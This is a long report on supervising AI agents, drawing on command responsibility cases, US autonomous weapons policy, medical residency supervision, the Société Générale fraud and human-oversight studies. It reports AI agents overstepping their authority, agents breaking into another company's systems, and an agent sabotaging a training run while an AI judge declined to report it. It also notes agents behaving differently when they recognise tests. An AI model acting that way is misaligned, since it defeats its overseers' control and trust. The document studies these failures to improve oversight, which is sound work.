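General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944, during the American invasion. His troops killed thousands of civilians and prisoners. In December 1945 a US military commission convicted him of failing to control them, without direct proof that he had ordered the killings or known about them. It relied largely on how widespread and organised the crimes were. Yamashita argued that the American attack had cut his communications. Naval troops who stayed in Manila after he had ordered a withdrawal did much of the killing there. In *In re Yamashita*, decided in February 1946, the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand by six votes to two. The majority held that a commander must take the measures within his power that are appropriate in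 the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners, but it did not review the evidence. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's control of his army and had then charged him with losing it. The US Army hanged Yamashita later that month.

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement that sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002, at the request of its president. The troops murdered, raped and looted. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo but could reach his officers by radio and satellite phone. In 2016 an International Criminal Court trial chamber found that he had effective control of the troops and knew of their crimes. It convicted him under Article 28 and sentenced him to 18 years. Bemba had set up an inquiry, put a few soldiers on trial and written to a United Nations representative, but the judges found these steps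 inadequate and meant mainly to protect his movement's reputation.

The appeals chamber acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country and had given his motives too much weight. It said that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to list things he might have done. The two dissenting judges thought the evidence supported the conviction and that the majority should have deferred more to the trial chamber.

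The cases are not fully comparable, because the Supreme Court was deciding whether the commission could lawfully try Yamashita, while the ICC was applying a treaty that did not exist in 1946. Still, Yamashita was hanged even though he had lost contact with many of his troops, and Bemba was acquitted after the trial court had found that he was in contact with his and knew of their crimes. This body of law does not offer a settled standard for remote supervision.

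### Can a machine be a subordinate?

The main objection to treating whoever deploys an AI agent as its commander is that Article 28 makes a commander responsible for somebody else's crime, and a machine can't commit one. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and the ICC can try only human beings. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a school for a barracks, there may be no underlying crime for which the commander could be responsible. The duty to punish makes no sense either, because imprisonment would neither punish software nor deter another copy of it.

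The reply is that the commander can be answerable for his or her own conduct. The law of war already obliges people who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians, or who ignores reports that it is hitting the wrong things, has done something wrong that doesn't depend on what the machine intended. On this view the weapon is equipment, and the elements of command responsibility are useful mainly as a checklist for judging the person who used it. They translate fairly well:

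| Element | With human forces | Closest equivalent with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Troops obey the commander's orders | The supervisor can pause the agent, reduce its permissions or withdraw it |
| Knowledge | Reports, complaints, patterns of abuse | Test results, logs of actions, alarms, earlier incidents |
| Prevention | Training, clear orders, moving unreliable troops | Testing, limits on area and targets, a stop command that works |
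| Punishment or referral | Arrest and trial, or a report to prosecutors | Repairing or retiring the system, and reporting the people at fault |

The reply leaves a gap when a weapon has passed proper tests, the commander has used it as intended, and it fails in a way nobody foresaw. The commander has done nothing blameworthy, so nobody may be criminally responsible, although a human soldier who did the same thing deliberately would be. This doesn't prove that the commander should be convicted, since some harms caused by people aren't crimes either. But the gap widens as machines make more of the decisions. Removing a commander from post, as the US Navy did after the Fitzgerald collision, does not require a crime, so it carries over to machines more easily than Article 28 does. Compensation is a separate matter of civil law.

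Constructive knowledge also depends on someone collecting information. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may change. If it doesn't, a commander may truthfully plead ignorance, and a court would have to decide whether that ignorance was itself the failure.

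### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It divides weapons by who selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sets out the categories:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.
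- An operator-supervised autonomous system can do the same, but a person watches and can step in.
- A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A weapon's category depends on how a force uses it as well as on what it can do. Anduril, a defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", supervising a machine that can carry out the whole mission. But the operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The drone can therefore do more than it is authorised to do, which is the distinction between ability and authority used for Yue's inbox agent.

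Under the directive, all these systems must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined the phrase precisely. As Just Security notes, American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. So this duty stays with them even when the machine picks the target.

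The directive does not ban any particular type of weapon. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon can waive most of this review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems that these weapons raise.

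Other governments use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "clear human responsibility" in NATO's principles, while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Even this last phrase, which sounds strictest, is ambiguous. Such phrases give little guidance on how closely a commander must watch a particular machine, the question that divided the judges in Bemba's case.

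On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

The same memorandum limits who can stop a military AI system. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on or prevent its use. The White House's reason is that suppliers shouldn't be able to interrupt a military operation. The requirement keeps the decision to stop a system inside the chain of command, but it also removes an outside check if the chain of command fails to act.

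Targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But a commander who monitors has less control than one who initiates, because the attack goes ahead if the commander does nothing.

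Congress may write some of the policy into law. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would involve.

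### Delegating authority to a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, often under a single operator. The operator can't approve each movement, so most of the drones' authority to act has to be settled before launch. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

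Just Security considers a case that resembles the lieutenant's bridge. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected that specific group of targets. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

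If the commander's intent was to destroy those tanks, searching for them looks like disciplined initiative. If it was to break up an attack, the tanks' dispersal may already have achieved that. Either way, the drones would now be deciding which tanks belonged to the original formation, a judgment a person had made before. If they then made an unlawful attack, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility, and there would be no human pilot who could be held accountable for the new decision.

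*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), proposes a system for settling such questions beforehand. An independent registry would tie each agent to an identified person or organisation. A legal document that software can also read would set out the agent's authority, and the software would check each act the document covers before the agent performed it. Anything the document didn't resolve would go to a named person. If an agent copied itself, the copy would need its own entry, so an unregistered copy could be recognised as unauthorised. Blycha and colleagues extend the scheme to military use, where an officer would be accountable for the system and the mission plan would be one of these documents. They also ask what the chain of command is among the agents, which matters because agents working in teams have sometimes formed hierarchies that nobody assigned.

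This would help with attribution, since investigators could see who had granted what authority. Somebody would still have to decide what that authority should be and define "formation" precisely enough for software to tell when one has ceased to exist. Referring the question to a named person also requires a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that Ukrainian intelligence says can operate without such a link.

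A commander who expects jamming therefore has to decide in advance what the swarm should do if it loses contact. The order might permit an attack only while the tanks remain within a set distance of one another, and otherwise send the drones home. That would waste some flights and let some tanks escape. The swarm would also lack the freedom that mission command gives a lieutenant, who can be trained for years and tried if she abuses it.

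## How do hospitals, banks and law firms supervise junior staff?

Civilian employers can usually watch junior staff work before letting them act alone. Hospitals have turned this into explicit rules about who may do what and how closely they must be supervised.

### Levels of supervision in medicine

In the United States, newly qualified doctors train in hospitals as residents. An attending physician, who is fully qualified, has ultimate responsibility for each patient. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the training programmes, and ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) define the levels of supervision that every programme must use:

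- Direct supervision means that the supervising doctor is in the room for the key parts of the encounter, or follows it live over a remote link.
- Indirect supervision means that the supervisor isn't watching but is immediately available to give advice, and can start supervising directly if necessary.
- Oversight means that the supervisor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback.

First-year residents start under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident's training and ability and on how complicated and urgent the patient's condition is, so it can change for the same resident within a day. ACGME also requires programmes to set out when a resident must contact the supervisor, and each resident must know the limits of their authority.

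Under a scheme like this, Yue's agent would have gone back to closer supervision when it moved from the test inbox to her real one, because it had built its good record on an easier inbox where mistakes could do less harm.

### Entrusting one task at a time

In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed basing supervision on entrustable professional activities (EPAs). An EPA is a piece of professional work that supervisors let a trainee do unsupervised once they have shown the specific competence it needs. A trainee can therefore work independently on one task and under close supervision on another, whatever their year of training.

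Supervisors rate how much supervision a trainee needs for each activity. On the scale in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, a study of radiation technologists in Taiwan, trainees at the lowest level may only observe. They next act alongside a supervisor, and then alone with a supervisor standing by. After that they work under indirect supervision, where the supervisor checks everything at first and later only the key items. Finally, they work independently and then teach others.

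*Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa* describes a scheme in which a committee reads the trainee's portfolio and considers whether it has enough entries to support an entrustment decision. According to *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, supervisors in medical physics consider a trainee's competence and also whether the trainee reports results honestly, admits mistakes and knows when to seek help. Entrustment can be temporary. An occupational therapy EPA in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* has an expiry date.

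Supervisors also make quick decisions during the working day about how closely to watch a trainee. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student taking the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student go in alone and judge the work from the student's summary. If the patient were a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, the supervisor might want to be in the room, even though the task and the student are the same.

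EPAs are popular, but *Entrustable Professional Activities for Chinese Standardized Residency Training* acknowledges that little empirical evidence supports using them to assess trainees. The argument for them is mostly theoretical.

### Two trials of closer supervision

In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) tested whether closer supervision of residents makes patients safer. They ran a nine-month randomised trial on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. Each of 22 attending physicians provided both increased and standard supervision, in random order. Under increased supervision, they joined the residents' morning rounds on patients already in the hospital. Under standard supervision, they stayed away from those rounds but were available. Even then, they directly supervised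 the care of new admissions and met the residents later in the day to discuss the other patients (PSNet, *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety*, 2019).

The trial covered 1,259 patients. There were 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision (95% confidence interval 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 under increased supervision (76.9 to 104.0). The second rate is about 15% lower, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21).

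This result doesn't rule out an effect from closer supervision. A range calculated from the p-value shows that the data are compatible with anything from roughly 9 more errors to 42 fewer per 1,000 patient-days. A reduction near 42 would matter a great deal to patients. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial for The Hospitalist, pointed out that it took place at a single hospital whose programme emphasises residents' autonomy. Residents elsewhere may be less used to managing without an attending.

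The trial did find drawbacks to having an attending on rounds. First-year residents spoke for 55 minutes when an attending was present and 64 minutes when one was not, and 72% felt autonomous with an attending present, compared with 91% without. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they had taken part, although the measured error rate had not clearly improved. A supervisor's belief that watching helps is therefore weak evidence that it does.

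The other trial concerned nights in intensive care. By 2013, a third of academic intensive care units in the United States and nearly three quarters of units in Europe kept a specialist, called an intensivist, in the hospital overnight. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, tested this practice for a year at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist worked in the unit from 7 pm to 7 am alongside the residents. In the other weeks, the residents worked without an intensivist but could telephone the daytime intensivists at home.

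Among 1,598 patients, those admitted on nights with an intensivist left the unit no sooner than the rest, and 19% of them died there, compared with 18% of the others. The confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 0.90 to 1.28, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or a larger harm. Kerlin and colleagues also found no significant benefit for the sickest patients or in the months when the residents were least experienced.

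Kerlin and colleagues suggested that the unit may have had little room to improve because it already had intensivists all day, and that handing patients over to a different doctor at night may have cancelled out some of the benefit. They also suggested that good residents who can phone a specialist may do as well as residents with one beside them. The residents had to discuss every new admission and every critical event with a more senior doctor within an hour, and the intensivists at home typically took two calls a night. Kerlin and colleagues warned against applying the result to hospitals with fewer or less well-trained residents.

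Both trials tested whether adding a supervisor's presence helps when juniors are competent and know when to ask. Neither compared supervision with no supervision. AI agents often don't know when to ask. In AuthorizationBench, agents that overstepped and also consulted their principal usually asked too late. Phoning a supervisor would not have helped patients much if the residents had also called too late. So the trials don't justify leaving agents unsupervised, but they suggest putting some of the supervision effort into rules about when to ask.

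### The Société Générale case

Residents mostly want their supervisors to know what is happening to the patient, but banks also have to supervise people who may want to hide what they are doing.

Jérôme Kerviel joined Société Générale, a large French bank, in 2000. He began in the middle office, which records and checks trades, and became a trader in 2005. His job was to profit from small price differences between similar investments. He had to balance what he bought against what he sold, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would make little difference. The bank limited his desk of eight traders to a combined net exposure of €125 million, meaning the amount left after purchases and sales offset each other.

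Kerviel instead bet on the direction of the market, and hid the bets behind fictitious trades that seemed to balance them. At times in 2007 his real position reached about €30 billion. By 18 January 2008 it stood at about €49 billion, nearly 400 times the limit for the whole desk and more than the bank's own market value. The bank discovered the position that weekend and sold it over three days in a falling market. It lost €6.4 billion on the sale, or €4.9 billion after counting the profit of about €1.5 billion that he had concealed at the end of 2007.

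The bank's General Inspection department published its findings in May 2008 under the name Mission Green. The inspectors counted more than 70 alerts between mid-2006 and January 2008 that could have exposed the fraud. They had gone to many different people:

| Who received alerts | What they did |
|---|---|
| Operations staff, who process and check trades | Asked Kerviel about odd entries and generally accepted his answers |
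| Accounting staff | Queried unexplained differences between sets of figures, and closed the queries once the figures agreed |
| Compliance staff, who had two letters from the exchange Eurex in November 2007 | Replied on the basis of Kerviel's own explanations |
| His managers, who received some of the messages about anomalies | Did not follow them up |

The inspectors found that staff had mostly carried out the checks in their procedures. But the procedures did not require them to test whether Kerviel's explanations were true, or to warn someone senior when the sums were large, and few did so on their own initiative. Each department saw a single anomaly, which a recording error could have explained. Nobody put the alerts together, although the anomalies would have been much harder to explain away as a group.

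His managers were in a better position to notice a pattern, but his immediate manager left in January 2007 and the bank didn't fill the post until April. The replacement had little trading experience. Banks commonly make traders take long holidays so that a colleague has to run their positions and may notice something wrong, but Kerviel told police that he took only four days off in 2007.

OpenAI also missed warnings before discovering in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

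In July 2008 the Commission bancaire, then the French banking regulator, reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. It found serious deficiencies in the bank's internal controls, especially in supervision by managers, and held that these had allowed the fraud to grow for a long time.

In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data into the bank's computers. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the entire €4.9 billion. He had argued that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. An appeal court upheld the judgment in 2012. In 2014 France's highest court upheld the conviction but overturned the order to repay, because the appeal judges had not taken the bank's own faults into account when they set the damages.

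In September 2016, the Versailles Court of Appeal held Kerviel partly responsible for the loss and ordered him to pay €1 million, about 0.02% of it. The judges found that the bank's many failures of organisation and control had played a major part in letting the loss become so large. Kerviel remained guilty of the crimes. The courts treated his guilt for starting the fraud separately from the bank's responsibility for the size of the loss, so the 0.02% doesn't measure his share of the blame.

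### Why the checkers must be independent

The operations and accounting staff who checked Kerviel's work were formally independent, since they worked outside his chain of command, but they got much of their information from him. His explanation of an anomaly was often the only evidence they had, and he knew from his time in the middle office what sort of answer would satisfy them.

Staff stopped Kerviel's fraud once they checked his trades with an outside source. In January 2008, they contacted a bank he had named as the other party to some of the trades, and the bank did not recognise them.

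A checker therefore needs information that the person under review doesn't control, and the authority to halt the work or take a concern to someone who can. Checkers' pay and prospects must not depend on the success of the person they check, because everyone who shares in a trader's apparent profits has a reason to favor that trader. Société Générale formally separated its checkers from its traders, but the checkers had too little information, authority and independence.

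A monitor that relies on an AI agent's own summary of its work is in the same position as the operations staff who accepted Kerviel's explanations. It would do better to read the email server's or payment system's records, which the agent should not be able to edit.

### Supervising duties in law firms

Law firms can rarely check a junior lawyer's work against an outside record in this way, because much of it is judgment. The profession instead holds individual senior lawyers responsible for supervision. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, cover the supervision of junior lawyers in Rule 5.1 and of nonlawyer assistants in Rule 5.3.

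Both rules require partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance of proper conduct. They also require a lawyer who directly supervises someone to make reasonable efforts to ensure that this person behaves properly. A supervisor can breach these duties by supervising badly, even without knowing of any particular misconduct.

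Responsibility for the junior's own misconduct is narrower. A lawyer is responsible if they ordered the misconduct, or knew the facts and approved it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they knew of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to take reasonable action. This requires actual knowledge, unlike the rule for military commanders, who can be responsible if they should have known.

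Rule 5.3 may fit AI agents better than command responsibility does. A supervising lawyer's duty of reasonable care doesn't depend on the assistant being guilty of anything, so it applies even if the assistant is a machine that can't be guilty. In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to generative AI. It advised managers to set clear policies on its use and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that staff comply with their professional duties when using it. The rules assign these duties to particular people, as do banking regimes that name a responsible senior manager.

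### What carries over to AI agents

Graded independence carries over fairly directly. The Taiwanese entrustment scale, slightly condensed, has close equivalents for an agent:

| Trainee's level | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Observes only | Reads and summarises but cannot change anything |
| Acts with a supervisor present | Acts while a person watches and can stop it |
| Works alone, and the supervisor checks everything | Prepares changes that take effect only after a person approves them |
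| Works alone, and the supervisor checks key items | Needs approval only for deletions, payments and similar steps |
| Works independently | Acts within set permissions, and a person reviews the records later |
| Teaches or supervises others | Directs or checks other agents |

An agent could have different levels of supervision for different tasks, as a trainee does. It might send meeting invitations independently while a person approves every payment. The deployer can enforce these levels through permissions, so they don't have to depend on the agent remembering them.

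The reasons for trusting someone at a given level carry over less well to agents. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that people delegate to one another partly because misconduct has consequences for whoever commits it. His example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either might hide a real fault in the model. A scientist tempted to do the same knows it could end their career. The agent has no career, professional standing or reputation to lose. Engineers may retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben regards this as repairing a tool. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the agent, a mismatch he calls "accountability asymmetry".

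Kerviel had all of these things to lose, and the risk of losing them did not stop him. Career stakes can also make matters worse, because they give people a reason to hide mistakes and a bonus to chase. An agent has no bonus, but training that rewards finished tasks may have a similar effect. DeBardeleben accepts that the pressure of consequences is often weak and sometimes unfair, and claims only that it exists before a person acts. That seems right, since most traders don't do what Kerviel did, and fear of being caught is presumably part of the reason.

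DeBardeleben warns that giving agents something to lose would be risky, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down or hide its defects to keep its authority. He proposes instead that the process suggesting an action should never be its only reviewer. In his scheme, one component drafts a change and another examines it and the evidence for it. Sensitive changes need further approval. A restricted component then carries out the change, and an auditor later reads the whole record to check whether the agent's reach has gradually grown.

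This kind of separation works only if the reviewers miss different things. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of departures. The chance that two reviewers both miss one is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If their errors are independent, this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the second is a copy of the first and misses the same departures, it is 0.1 × 1, or 10%. Real pairs fall in between. Using models from different companies helps, but DeBardeleben cautions that models with similar training data and methods will still share many faults. He cites a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

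The same problem arises among the agents doing the work. If one resident misunderstands a drug dose, the others on the ward probably don't, but every copy of an agent shares its faults, so thousands of copies may make the same mistake on the same day. But the developer can correct all the copies at once, which no hospital can do with its residents.

Trust in a person also builds up slowly, whereas an agent's record can suddenly lose its value. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a departure, a standard rule of thumb is that its true departure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tasks, the rate could still be as high as 1%. This limit applies to future work only if the new tasks resemble the past ones, which Yue's did not, and the agent stays the same. After a developer updates the model, the 300 tasks are the record of a different system, even if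 the product keeps its name. People change too, but rarely so abruptly. A sensible precaution would be for the agent's independence to expire at each update until it passes the tests again, similar to the expiry date on the occupational therapy EPA. Agents can repeat such tests quickly, unlike trainees, but they sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

### The case for ordinary management

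Some people would consider most of this unnecessary. Society holds the manufacturers and operators of autopilots and medical devices responsible, not the devices themselves, and those manufacturers and operators have every reason to take care. On this view, an AI agent is one more piece of equipment, and it needs the controls that any competent operations team already uses, such as narrow permissions, approval for risky changes and good records.

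DeBardeleben raises this objection himself and calls it partly right. He doesn't want to make the model a legal person or shift blame away from the deployer, and he concedes that his controls are ordinary engineering. But he replies that liability mostly takes effect after the harm, and something still has to stop the agent from dropping the diagnostic check. If the deployer's responsibility leads it to install those controls beforehand, the two positions are nearly the same.

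The Société Générale case partly supports the objection, because the failures there were mundane. The bank left a manager's post empty, and its staff accepted explanations without testing them. Better management would probably have caught Kerviel without any new theory of trust. But the case also shows how much ordinary management can leave undone while its procedures appear to be working. Société Générale had limits, checking departments and more than 70 alerts, and it was dealing with one trader over about a year and a half. A company running many agents will have far more alerts to read and much less time to read them.

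## How well can a person supervise a working agent?

The staff who checked a trader's work at Société Générale saw it in pieces, and mostly afterwards. Someone supervising an AI agent can often read every step it takes and set its limits beforehand. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people do either.

### Four ways to supervise

A supervisor can act at different points in a run:

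- Steering comes before the run. The supervisor limits the files, tools and money the agent can use, and may revise its plan or give it part of the solution.
- Approval makes the agent stop before an action and wait for a yes or no.
- Real-time monitoring means following the agent's actions as they happen and interrupting if something looks wrong.
- Auditing means reading the results and records after the run and correcting mistakes.

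Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers often began supervising an agent before it had done anything, by restricting what it could do and working out the plan with it.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes four components of effective oversight. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret its steps as well as its results. Control means being able to direct it, for instance by forbidding certain actions. Intervention means stepping in early enough to pause, redirect or undo the work.

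Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. Passi and Singh think that companies building agents put too much of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a readable account of what the agent has done.

### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary scientific work. In one task, an agent had data on how fast fruit flies moved while a light turned on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Its final figures fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team read the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were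 close to the true average.

Reading an agent's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or gave up reading it because it was too long.

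A well-chosen cue can save much of this reading. In another task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs on one graph. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has already gone wrong. But the graph can't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph would still look right.

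The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run. A scientist who has to spell out every step has also done much of the work. These examples all come from one laboratory, where the team examined runs after they had finished, so they provide little evidence of how well people can monitor an agent while it works.

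### Permission rules written in advance

Because reading and watching are demanding, people might prefer to decide as much as possible in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether deciding in advance protects them better. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which covered email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 overreached, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

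Each participant worked under one of three arrangements. With individual approval, they allowed or refused every action. With model screening, a language model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. With standing rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions that fit none of the categories ran automatically.

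| Arrangement | Participants | Overreaching actions stopped | Required actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | 34 | 142 of 238 (59.6%) | 5.9% |
| Model screening | 44 | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 3.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 97 of 245 (39.6%) | At least 2.9% |

The last figure includes the 11 required actions that "never" rules blocked but not any that participants refused when asked. Yan reports that most required actions went ahead under all three arrangements.

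After statistical adjustment, the share of overreaching actions stopped was 20 percentage points lower with standing rules than with individual approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from model screening was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the randomly assigned participants alone.

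The standing rules protected people poorly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% under individual approval. The reason isn't clear, but part of the gap may arise because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which left the more permissive participants answering. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules.

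Before the simulated day, participants said which sample actions an assistant should never take. When 56 such actions later came up as prompts under the standing rules, they approved 24. This suggests that some approvals were failures, even though a principal who agrees to an action beforehand, such as buying a lounge pass, gives the agent authority for it. Participants may have been less careful than they would be at home, since no real money or data was involved.

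### Approving plans and interrupting runs

A person can also approve a whole plan instead of individual actions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan. But once a problematic action was visible, having a plan did not give participants a comparable advantage in correcting it. Reviewing a plan therefore seems to help mainly by preventing problematic actions.

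Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Closer attention to plans may explain only part of this gap, because a plan also contains more that a user might want to change. Mittal and colleagues propose organising the display of a run around the user's expectations of how the agent should do the task. The user could then revise those expectations during the run instead of approving each action.

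As people gain experience with agents, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that experienced users did so more often. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, according to the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

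Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes this to mean that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. That is plausible, but someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the change may reflect people adjusting their settings as they got to know the product. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a departure from the plan, since users also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds.

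### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each of which takes 60 consequential actions an hour, and each review takes 20 seconds:

10 × 60 × 20 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

That is the attention needed for every hour of the agents' work. A reviewer who never takes a break can review 180 actions an hour, enough for three agents. If all ten agents have to wait for approval, they will work at 30% of normal speed.

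Yan's participants who approved every action took about 8 seconds over each. Even at that fast pace, a reviewer would need about 80 minutes for 600 actions.

The supervisor can instead review actions in batches, sort them by risk, or check a sample. The figures below assume that reviewing a batch of ten actions takes one minute, reviewing one action on its own takes 20 seconds, and a tenth of all actions are high-risk.

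| Method | Attention per hour of work | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of ten | 60 minutes | A bad action that the reviewer overlooks among nine ordinary ones |
| Approval of high-risk actions only | 20 minutes | Any departure sorted into the low-risk tier |
| Approval of high-risk actions and a random 5% check of the rest | 29 minutes | About 95% of the departures in the low-risk tier |

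Batching gives the reviewer about 6 seconds for each action. It also delays review, because an agent working at this rate takes ten minutes to fill a batch. The reviewer must either approve ten steps before the agent takes any of them, which amounts to approving a short plan, or review the actions after the agent has taken them.

Sorting an agent's steps by risk saves the most time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging and later checks for low-risk steps such as ordinary navigation, and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. It also recommends favoring reversible actions, such as saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin, which makes a wrong approval less harmful.

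This approach depends on sorting tools accurately. Yan tested software that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sorting by harm would also let through actions that overstep the agent's authority without doing direct harm, which were common in AuthorizationBench.

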